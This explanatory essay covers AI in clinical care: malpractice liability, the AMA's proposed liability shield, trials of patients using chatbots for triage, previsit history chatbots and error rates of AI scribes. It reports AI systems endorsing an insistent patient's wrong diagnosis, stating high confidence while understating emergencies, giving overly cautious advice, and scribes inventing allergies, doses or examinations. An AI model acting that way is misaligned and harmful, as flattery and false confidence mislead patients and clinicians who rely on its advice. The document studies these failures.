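Because they randomly assigned participants, these experiments are good evidence that an AI flag changes how individuals judge a doctor, but they are poor evidence of how often doctors will lose in court. Participants read a short summary, whereas jurors hear lawyers cross-examine opposing experts. A judge may also keep the AI's output or its error rate from the jury.

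Jurors also deliberate, which could widen or shrink the effect. If twelve people each have a 56% chance of siding with the patient, at least seven of them will start out on his side in about 56% of juries. If each has a 73% chance, the figure is about 92%. If the initial majority usually prevails, a 17-point difference between individuals can become a 36-point difference between juries. Deliberation could instead shrink the effect, for instance if one juror points out that even good radiologists miss things.

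Attitudes may change too. Penn State quotes Bernstein as saying that perceptions of AI are evolving quickly. Jurors who use chatbots every day and have seen them make mistakes may not assume that a medical program was right.

### Court decisions so far

Courts have decided few malpractice cases involving AI, and none of those described here settles how to judge a doctor who overruled a correct flag. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026), Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023, and the software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors.

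That reasoning lets developers cite the doctor's final say to argue that they aren't liable. A company can advertise a tool as accurate while its contract makes someone else responsible for relying on it. One state ruling doesn't establish a general rule, but a 2020 review of law in the UK and Ireland, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

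Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are now concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He was speaking about AI in general, and medicine is more complicated because a licensed professional usually stands between the product and the person it harms.

Lawsuits over a new technology often come years after its introduction. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites Berlin's figures for Cook County, Illinois, where the first suit came more than 10 years after ultrasound was introduced, 8 years after CT scanning and 4 years after MRI. Many claims also end in private settlements, which create no precedent. The shortage of rulings is therefore weak evidence that AI tools rarely harm patients.

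### The AMA's proposed liability shield

Doctors' organisations want legislatures to act before the courts do. They rely partly on a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, in which Johns Hopkins researchers argued that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the doctor as controlling the technology. According to Bettelheim, the researchers observed that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

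Whether it is fair to shift blame to the doctor depends on how much control she has. When a program flags a scan, she can read the scan herself. But she can't inspect the data that trained the program, and she may not know that it relied on an outdated diagnosis or lacked blood results when it made a recommendation. Blaming her for errors caused by these data problems is unlikely to prevent them.

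In late October 2026, the AMA published a framework that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Under such a clause, one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's legal losses, so a hospital could have to pay for a vendor's mistake.

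In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws with these provisions:

- Physicians would be protected from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product.

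The last provision is the best justified. A doctor who must use a tool has lost much of the control that would make her responsible for it, and the hospital that chose the tool could have tested it first.

Shielding doctors from lawsuits is harder to defend from a patient's point of view. A patient who can't sue the doctor has to sue the company, which may be much more difficult. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted by Medical Brief, says patients may struggle to find out how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the software caused the harm. The doctor, hospital and company may also blame one another. Compulsory insurance ensures that a company can pay damages, but the patient must first win the case.

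The shield's effect would also depend heavily on what "used as intended" means. If the instructions require the doctor to check the advice, a doctor who skipped the check would get no protection. One who checked carefully may already have met the standard of care, so the shield would mainly spare her the cost and uncertainty of a trial. If the instructions don't require a check, the shield would give doctors less reason to make one.

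The proposal might also make doctors defer more to the tool. It covers injuries caused by AI products, so it would presumably not protect a radiologist who dismisses a correct flag, because the product worked properly. Mock jurors judged that case most harshly. If the proposal cut her risk of losing a lawsuit after following wrong advice from 50% to 10%, then by the earlier calculation she would have to be 88% sure of herself before rejecting the tool's advice, up from 59%.

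Developers also object that they don't examine the patient and can't stop a hospital from choosing a poor cut-off or a doctor from leaving out half the history. They argue that compulsory insurance would raise prices and could keep small companies out of the market, especially while insurers have few past claims to base premiums on. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has no reported position on the shield, but it is urging the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

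Some companies may accept more liability without a new law. Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance, and Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability. Doctronic is less able than most companies to blame a doctor, because no doctor signs off on its chatbot's prescription renewals.

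## Patients who ask a chatbot

When a patient at home asks a chatbot about a pain, no clinician sees the answer before the patient acts on it. The dermatologists in Chanda's study could often reject a wrong answer because they already knew the right one, but most patients don't know enough to check the advice this way.

### No training, no examination and sometimes no alternative

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably and about equally. Fifteen raters are too few to establish much, but lay users in Xu's skin study also found poor explanations persuasive.

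Patients can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to judge how urgently people with mental-health problems needed care and to state their confidence. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 that understated the urgency of an emergency.

Few patients seem to check a chatbot's answer elsewhere. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 63 people who had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, and 30 had followed its advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, so these users may have treated much of what they read as background information.

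A chatbot can't examine a patient. A doctor who hears "stomach pain" asks where it hurts and presses on the abdomen, but a patient typing to a chatbot has to guess which details matter.

Doctors and patients also differ in what they would do without AI. A doctor who ignores a tool still treats the patient, but a person who doesn't ask a chatbot may phone a clinic, search the web, ask a relative or wait. A mediocre answer could help someone who would have waited and harm someone who would have gone to hospital.

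### Who asks, and why

For the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June. They found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons:

| Reason | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| To get information quickly | 28% |
| To work out what is causing symptoms | 25% |
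| To get information at little or no cost | 22% |
| To learn about treatments | 22% |
| To learn more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22% |
| To understand lab results | 20% |
| To ask about something uncomfortable to discuss | 18% |
| To help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% |

The last reason is among the riskiest, because a wrong answer can keep someone at home. It applies to about 44% of the people who use chatbots for health (15 ÷ 34). *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that in a 2026 poll by KFF, a health-policy organisation, 41% of users said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

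In an October 2025 Pew survey, 59% of US adults said they never used chatbots for health information, and only 7% said they did so often or extremely often, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*.

In the June survey, 47% of users called the information they got very or extremely helpful, and only 5% called it unhelpful. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because someone a chatbot wrongly reassured may not know it yet.

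### Medical records in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can connect fitness trackers, upload lab results and ask for an explanation, according to Mount Sinai, a New York health system. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that in July the company introduced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for sharing medical records. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). But the company also presented it as a way to get advice on how urgently to see a clinician, and many users will treat that advice as a decision about whether to go.

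Giving a chatbot access to a patient's records could prevent some mistakes. A man with weak kidneys who asks about a painkiller may not think to mention his kidneys, but his blood results would show the problem. The records won't include pain that started this morning, though, and they may contain an old diagnosis that a doctor has since ruled out. Users are also divided about sharing personal health information with a chatbot. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 29% would be very or extremely comfortable doing so and 26% would be uncomfortable.

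### 1,298 people and ten scenarios

The best evidence on how well people use chatbots comes from a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and imagined having the symptoms at home.

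The participants had to choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the controls, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

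They also gave the full scenarios to the models directly:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant then named one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

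On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition much less often than the models alone did. They also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the controls did.

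All four groups chose the right action about equally often. Overall, 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The trial found no evidence that these chatbots helped people, but the Oxford team goes too far when it says in its summary that people are "better off not using chatbots". The chatbots made no clear difference to what people chose to do, which usually matters more to their health than whether they can name the disease.

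Participants were not ill or frightened, and they received £2.25 for taking part. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic and leave out more. The scenarios covered mostly common conditions, which ordinary web pages explain well, so a chatbot might have a larger advantage with a rare disease.

### Where the right answer got lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Much of that 26-point drop probably occurred because participants left out details. Participants named a relevant condition in at most about 35% of their final answers, a further drop of at least 34 points.

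The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) gives an example of the first kind of loss. A participant whose scenario pointed to gallstones told the chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant had left out details of the pain's severity, location and frequency, which would probably have pointed to gallstones.

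Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot had asked. Doctors expect patients to leave things out and learn to ask about them, and de Dombal's form for abdominal pain made them ask. The Star, however, calls the omissions in these conversations user error.

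Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding on the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the chatbot gave part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed afterwards, 38.7% were relevant, so picking from the suggestions at random would have done nearly as well. One participant followed the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a better method, holding back some symptoms to see whether the chatbot's suggestion would fit them.

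A more accurate model would not necessarily solve this. Participants identified a relevant condition about half as often as the chatbots mentioned one. If that ratio stayed the same, participants using a model that mentioned one in every conversation would identify one about 50% of the time, little better than the controls' 47%. A model could help more by asking better questions before giving one clear recommendation.

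### Tests with newer models

The three models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three 2026 chatbots on breathing problems. Triage means deciding how soon and where a patient needs care, and undertriage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4.7% of all cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. Among high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%, respectively. The choice of chatbot matters a good deal, but the lay raters described earlier could hardly tell one from another.

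Existing alternatives to chatbots also make mistakes. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* gave ten cases to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the symptom checker that England's health service runs online. Both chatbots sent all five emergencies to hospital. The symptom checker missed one, a sudden form of glaucoma, and recommended a call with a nurse. Five emergencies are far too few to rank the three tools.

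Researchers wrote the patients' messages in both tests, so neither measured how well patients describe their symptoms or what they do with the answer. Simulating patients with another LLM is not an adequate substitute for testing real ones. When Bean and colleagues did this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated patients' results also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

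### ChatGPT Health and four emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot on 60 cases written for the study, each submitted in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. It failed to recommend the emergency department in 52% of clear emergencies, a figure that news outlets reported widely.

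The 52% is 33 errors in 64 responses to only four cases. The cases covered two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, each with and without test results. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The patient had used his inhaler four times without relief, but ChatGPT Health mostly advised him to see a doctor within a day or two.

On four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. The two sets combined have 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. The error rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers choose, so neither figure estimates how often the product fails real users. The asthma result is still serious because a person having such an attack could die while waiting for an appointment.

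The answer format also affects the rate of undertriage. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same cases. On the four emergency cases, the models undertriaged 17% of the time with the original exam-style instructions. When the cases were reworded as a patient might write them, the models undertriaged 21% of the time if they had to answer with a single letter and 50% if they could answer freely.

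Every one of those free-text errors was advice to get care the same day, which the researchers had to score as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale has no same-day option. Many free-text answers also told patients to check something before deciding whether to go to hospital. That may be good advice for someone who can check it, but it leaves the last step of triage to the patient, and Bean's participants were poor at that kind of step.

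In Ramaswamy's study, adding test results and examination findings raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly because normal results stopped it from sending people with minor illnesses to a doctor. The added information didn't help in emergencies, where undertriage went from 47% to 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one case, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his feelings, but in none when it also included normal blood results, which can't show whether someone is suicidal.

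### Severe harm in the NOHARM benchmark

Triage tests measure only whether the chatbot sends people to the right place. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that covers the rest of the advice, such as which tests and drugs a patient needs. It starts with 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed).

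An AI system makes an error when it recommends an action rated 1 to 3 or leaves out one rated 7 to 9. The error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed that the action is at the very end of the scale. The published rate is the share of cases with at least one severe error. It measures what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else, and it doesn't count patients who came to harm.

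Advice from the AI systems had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Even the worst system's rate was about a third lower, so patients who have no other source of advice seem better off asking a chatbot.

That comparison overstates how well a chatbot would serve a patient at home, because the cases came from doctors who had already examined the patient and knew what to report. Many of the recommended actions also need a doctor's order, so a patient who learns that he needs a heart scan still has to find someone to arrange it.

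The benchmark's scoring program often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors, so the true rates of severe errors may be lower than reported. But omissions are also the errors a patient is least likely to notice, since an incomplete answer can be entirely true.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI, but they often left out good suggestions it had made, a problem that is evidently not limited to laypeople.

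For questions from patients themselves, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers unsafe.

### Patients with a diagnosis already in mind

Several of Bean's participants asked leading questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which can steer the chatbot away from other possible causes. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested an extreme version of this with simulated patients. An LLM played the patient in 1,273 cases from a medical exam. In one condition it described the case neutrally, and in the other it insisted on a wrong diagnosis and played down the evidence against it, without leaving any out. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

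| Model | Right with a neutral patient | Right with an insistent patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% |

The weaker models mostly agreed with an insistent patient's wrong diagnosis. GPT-3.5 Turbo made errors in about 75% of consultations with such patients, and 81% of those errors matched the patient's own theory, compared with 33% expected by chance. It therefore endorsed the patient's wrong diagnosis in about 61% of all these consultations, compared with about 16% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

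OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, lost only about two points. Many current chatbots work similarly, so they may lose fewer points than the table's older models did, but this is a guess from one model. The simulated patients were also more stubborn than real ones and talked like exam questions.

Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with insistent patients by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Patients can do something similar by describing their symptoms before mentioning their own theory, then asking what else could explain them. This is easy, though the simulation suggests the benefit is small.

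### The case for asking a chatbot

Supporters argue that many people can't easily see a clinician, and that a chatbot is cheap, answers immediately and can explain a test result. These points justify relying on a chatbot only if its advice is also better than whatever the person would otherwise have had.

The claim about access is true for many people, but perhaps not for most users. Girish Nadkarni, senior author on the ChatGPT Health test, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real". Yet the groups that would gain most from easier access use chatbots less than others. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 28% of lower-income adults used them for health, compared with 48% of upper-income adults. Only 17% of people aged 65 or over did, although they tend to have more illness.

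Cost matters to a large minority of patients who use AI for health. In a West Health and Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults, 27% of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they couldn't (HealthDay, 2026). More than half of users, however, used AI in addition to seeing a doctor, either before or after the visit.

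A chatbot answers immediately, even at three in the morning, when the other options may be going to an emergency department or waiting for the clinic to open. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) quotes a woman who usually consults ChatGPT before booking an appointment, and who says "It'll let me know if something's serious or not". Using it this way helps her only if it judges severity correctly, since a wrong answer is worse than a delayed correct one.

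Asking a chatbot to explain test results is probably the safest of these uses. The patient can upload the whole report, so they are less likely to leave something out, and a doctor has usually ordered the test and will see the result too. Patients who understand a diagnosis may also ask better questions at the next visit. The main danger is that a patient takes a normal result as proof that nothing is wrong.

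The weakest part of the case for asking a chatbot is the claim that its advice is better than the alternative. In Bean's trial, it was no better than a search engine. NOHARM suggests it may be better than doing nothing, but that study used cases that doctors had written up.

### Delayed care, needless visits and a lawsuit

The most serious objection is that a chatbot may persuade a sick person to stay at home. Rebecca Payne, the family doctor who led the medical side of Bean's trial, warned in a statement from the University of Oxford that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous". Excessive caution is more common and less harmful. ChatGPT Health gave overly cautious advice in 65% of the cases that people could have managed at home, usually by recommending a routine appointment. With millions of users, this could lengthen the waits for appointments that lead people to use chatbots.

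CBS News reported that a man is suing OpenAI over what he alleges was bad medical advice. His allegation doesn't prove that the chatbot harmed him, and one lawsuit can't show how often chatbots cause harm. To decide whether the advice injured him, a court would need to consider what he would have done without it.

The same question decides whether chatbots help patients in general:

net change in emergencies treated = (people who would have stayed home × share who go because of the chatbot) − (people who would have gone × share who stay home because of it)

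Suppose a chatbot gets half of the first group to go to hospital and wrongly keeps 10% of the second group at home (both figures are invented).

| Of 100 people with an emergency | Would have gone anyway | Go because of the chatbot | Stay home because of it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy access to care | 90 | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Poor access to care | 50 | 25 | 5 | +20 |

At these rates, the chatbot does harm overall in the first population and good in the second, because it helps only where more than one person in six would have stayed at home. The gain also depends on whether people can act on the advice. If only a fifth of the people it persuaded in the second population could afford to go, the gain would fall from 25 to 5 and the net change would be zero.

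### Comparing patients with what they would have done otherwise

A trial could measure these quantities directly. Researchers would recruit people with new symptoms, ask what they planned to do, and then randomly offer half of them a chatbot. They would use medical records to see who got care, how quickly, and how they fared. Sorting the results by people's original plans would show whether the chatbot helped those who had planned to wait and harmed those who had planned to seek care. The researchers should also count needless visits.

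*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that surveys and experiments on self-diagnosis relied largely on what people said they intended to do rather than what they did.

Such a trial would have to be big. Suppose 2% of participants have an emergency and 40% of those normally get treatment too late. The researchers would need about 36,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. They also couldn't stop the comparison group from using ChatGPT at home. If half of that group did so and got the same benefit, the difference between the groups would halve and the trial would need about 138,000 participants. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health every week, according to CBS News, so the researchers should be able to recruit enough of them if OpenAI or a large health system agreed to help.

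## AI in the conversation between doctor and patient

Many people who ask a chatbot about a pain also see a doctor about it. The patient knows the symptoms but not which ones matter, and the chatbot had only what the patient typed. The doctor usually hasn't seen that exchange and may also be using AI tools that the patient knows nothing about.

### A patient brings a chatbot's answer

One in four US adults has used AI for health information or advice, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). The AMA survey found that physicians assume their patients use AI this way. Most accept it for general questions about health and medicines, but nearly half would never want patients to use AI to interpret scans or pathology results.

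Consulting a chatbot beforehand can make a doctor's visit more useful. Wolters Kluwer's *How patients feel about using AI in healthcare* reports that 26% of surveyed patients said they had sought care sooner after researching a symptom with AI, though the survey can't show how many needed earlier care. A patient may also arrive with the name of a disease the doctor hadn't considered. If he typed his symptoms into the chatbot when they began, the chat may include details he has since forgotten.

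Jordan Dale, a doctor at Houston Methodist Hospital, asks patients to take him through their whole exchange with a chatbot (Benton, 2026, *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*). He has found patients who left out some of their medicines, and chats that didn't cover whether a particular movement eased the pain. He can see from patients' questions what the chatbot's answer was based on.

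A chatbot's answer often adds little evidence. Suppose a man's symptoms suggest a 20% chance that his chest pain comes from his heart, and he tells the doctor that a chatbot blamed acid reflux. She might treat this as a separate test result that is three times as common in people without heart disease as in people with it (an invented figure). The odds of heart disease would then fall from 20:80 to 20:240, a probability of about 8%, and she might skip an ECG. But if the chatbot used only symptoms she has already considered, the probability should stay at 20%. Lowering it would count those symptoms twice, as the Danish doctors did with a dipstick result.

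The chatbot can also change what the patient says. After reading about reflux, the man may describe the burning feeling after meals and forget to mention that the pain also comes on when he climbs stairs. If the doctor types his account into her own LLM, it will probably suggest reflux too. The patient, the doctor and both AI systems would then agree because they all relied on the same incomplete account.

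The doctor can reduce this risk by taking the history and listing her own possible diagnoses before she reads the patient's chat. Experiments in which doctors answered before seeing advice support this, although those doctors received the advice directly and not through a patient. She should still read the chat afterwards, in case it names something she missed.

### A chatbot takes the history

A hospital can instead run the chat itself and give the doctor a summary. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this at two hospitals in western China, where patients often go straight to a specialist. The chatbot, PreA, ran on a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. It questioned patients by voice or text, then wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatment.

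The trial involved 111 specialists in 24 fields. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without it.

| | PreA alone | PreA with staff help | No PreA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 691 | 689 | 689 |
| Time with PreA | 3.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | – |
| Time with the specialist | 3.14 minutes | 3.17 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
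| Patients' rating of ease of communication (out of 5) | 3.99 | About the same | 3.44 |
| Doctors' rating of the report's value for coordinating care (out of 5) | 3.69 | About the same | 1.73 |

Consultations were 76 seconds shorter when patients had used PreA alone. Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with 4 seconds on the reports for the other patients, which reduced the time saved to about 65 seconds per patient. Patients spent longer, 6.7 minutes with PreA and the specialist instead of 4.4 with the specialist alone. That may not have bothered them much, since they typically waited about half an hour anyway.

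Specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it. The researchers didn't assign doctors to the trial at random, so the participants may have been faster to begin with.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the timings. Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and the reports for patients who hadn't used it gave only age and sex, so almost any useful summary would have scored better. The trial's main outcomes also didn't include whether the diagnosis was right or whether the patient recovered. A shorter visit could mean that PreA had already asked the routine questions, or that the doctor skipped a question she should have asked.

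Tao and colleagues also checked whether doctors were copying PreA's assessments. A classification program did little better than chance at telling the notes of patients who had used PreA from the notes of those who hadn't. The two sets of notes did not differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plan either. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly.

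This is good evidence that doctors did not copy PreA's reports wholesale, but the trial made copying difficult because doctors read the reports on the patient's phone and could not paste them into the record. The notes also might not show PreA's influence if a doctor accepted its diagnosis but recorded it in her usual few words. When the researchers compared the reports with the doctors' notes, the relevant part of the note was blank in roughly a quarter to a third of cases.

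Other results suggest that doctors did use PreA's opinions. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. Their notes conflicted with its reports in only 3% to 6% of cases. This may be because PreA was right or because the doctors followed it. To find out, researchers would have to ask some doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the report.

Before the trial, the team also trained a version of PreA further on recordings of 515 consultations at Chinese clinics. On simulated patients, that version left out a needed diagnosis in 30% of cases and left out needed tests in 39%, much like the hurried doctors in the recordings. A tool trained this way could pass some doctors' shortcuts on to others.

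### Software that drafts the note

An AI scribe records the visit, separates the speakers and turns their speech into text. An LLM then rewrites the transcript as a structured note. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* adds that scribes can also draft referrals and letters to patients. At Stanford, doctors record the visit on a phone, and within minutes the scribe drafts four parts of the note: the history, examination, results, and assessment and plan (*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*).

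In the best trials, AI scribes save doctors a little time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Nabla, use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or write notes as usual. Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the usual method, while DAX made no significant difference. HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits* reports that doctors with Nabla saved 41 seconds per note and the comparison group saved 18. For a doctor who sees 30 patients a day, the 23-second difference adds up to about 12 minutes.

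A second randomised trial gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe in three waves (UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*). Clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on documentation, with no loss of note quality, and felt less exhausted by work (Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*).

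Doctors may value the scribes for more than the time they save. Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham thinks the modest time savings in her team's study are unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout. A doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient, and she may find correcting a draft less tiring than writing one. Doctors may also overestimate the time saved. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, records showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most users reported saving hours a week outside clinic time.

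Doctors can save more time with an AI scribe by signing its draft notes without reading them, and a hospital that judges the scribe only by speed would count this as a success.

### How many notes contain errors

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The consultations were recordings or scripts from research collections and the team's own scenarios. AI models searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each suspected error. At least one suspected error survived this check in 177 notes (31.3%).

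The scribes had no access to patient records, and having it might have prevented them from inventing names and dates. Excluding those errors, the rate is 24.8%. Some of the remaining errors could change treatment. One scribe halved a dose of paracetamol, and another replaced ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two scribes wrote up telephone calls as though the doctor had examined the patient.

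The error rate depends heavily on how strictly researchers define an error. When Fox's team gave the same AI reviewer a more lenient instruction, the share of suspected errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. A hospital therefore can't compare two companies' published error rates unless the companies counted errors the same way.

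Doctors' own notes also contain mistakes. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits contained invented statements. The company that makes the AI scribe conducted the study.

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a doctor can notice an invented sentence when she reads the draft, but has to remember the conversation to notice a missing one. In the largest sentence-by-sentence check that Fox's team cites, 1.47% of note sentences were invented, and 3.45% of transcript sentences contained something the note left out. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one invented sentence (1 − 0.9853²⁰).

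Having a second AI system check a note doesn't reliably catch omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that LLMs can check what a note contains but do little better than chance at detecting what it omits.

### How one sentence becomes evidence

In one of Fox's test consultations, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording. The scribe's note listed an aspirin allergy. If he had been a real patient, the error could have spread like this:

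1. The doctor is running late and signs the note without checking it.
2. The allergy enters the patient's permanent record, with no sign that software supplied it.
3. Months later he arrives at an emergency department with a suspected heart attack. Aspirin is a standard early treatment, but the prescribing software warns against it.
4. The emergency doctor asks an LLM that can read the record, and it recommends avoiding aspirin.
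5. The hospital's letter to his family doctor repeats the allergy. A chatbot connected to his records later tells him he has it.

The emergency doctor sees a signed note, a software warning and an LLM's recommendation that agree, but all three come from one inaudible answer. She can correct the mistake by asking the patient, if he is well enough to reply and hasn't come to believe the record himself. The doctor who signed the note had a better chance of correcting it, because she had heard his answer.

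An error can also stop someone from acting. One scribe recorded a heart tracing as done that day, although the patient still had to arrange it with reception. The next clinician might assume somebody had already looked at the result.

AI scribes could limit this damage by marking unclear answers as unconfirmed and linking each sentence of the note to its source in the transcript. The patient, as the only other person who was there, can also help, but needs to know that software drafted the note and that it is worth checking.

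### Disclosure and informed consent

Disclosure means telling patients that their care involves an AI tool. Informed consent also requires that patients understand what the clinician proposes, its main risks and the alternatives, and that they agree freely, with the ability to refuse. At the University of Chicago, clinicians obtained informed consent before recording visits with a scribe (*Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*). Stanford's notes documented disclosure through a statement that the clinician had notified the patient.

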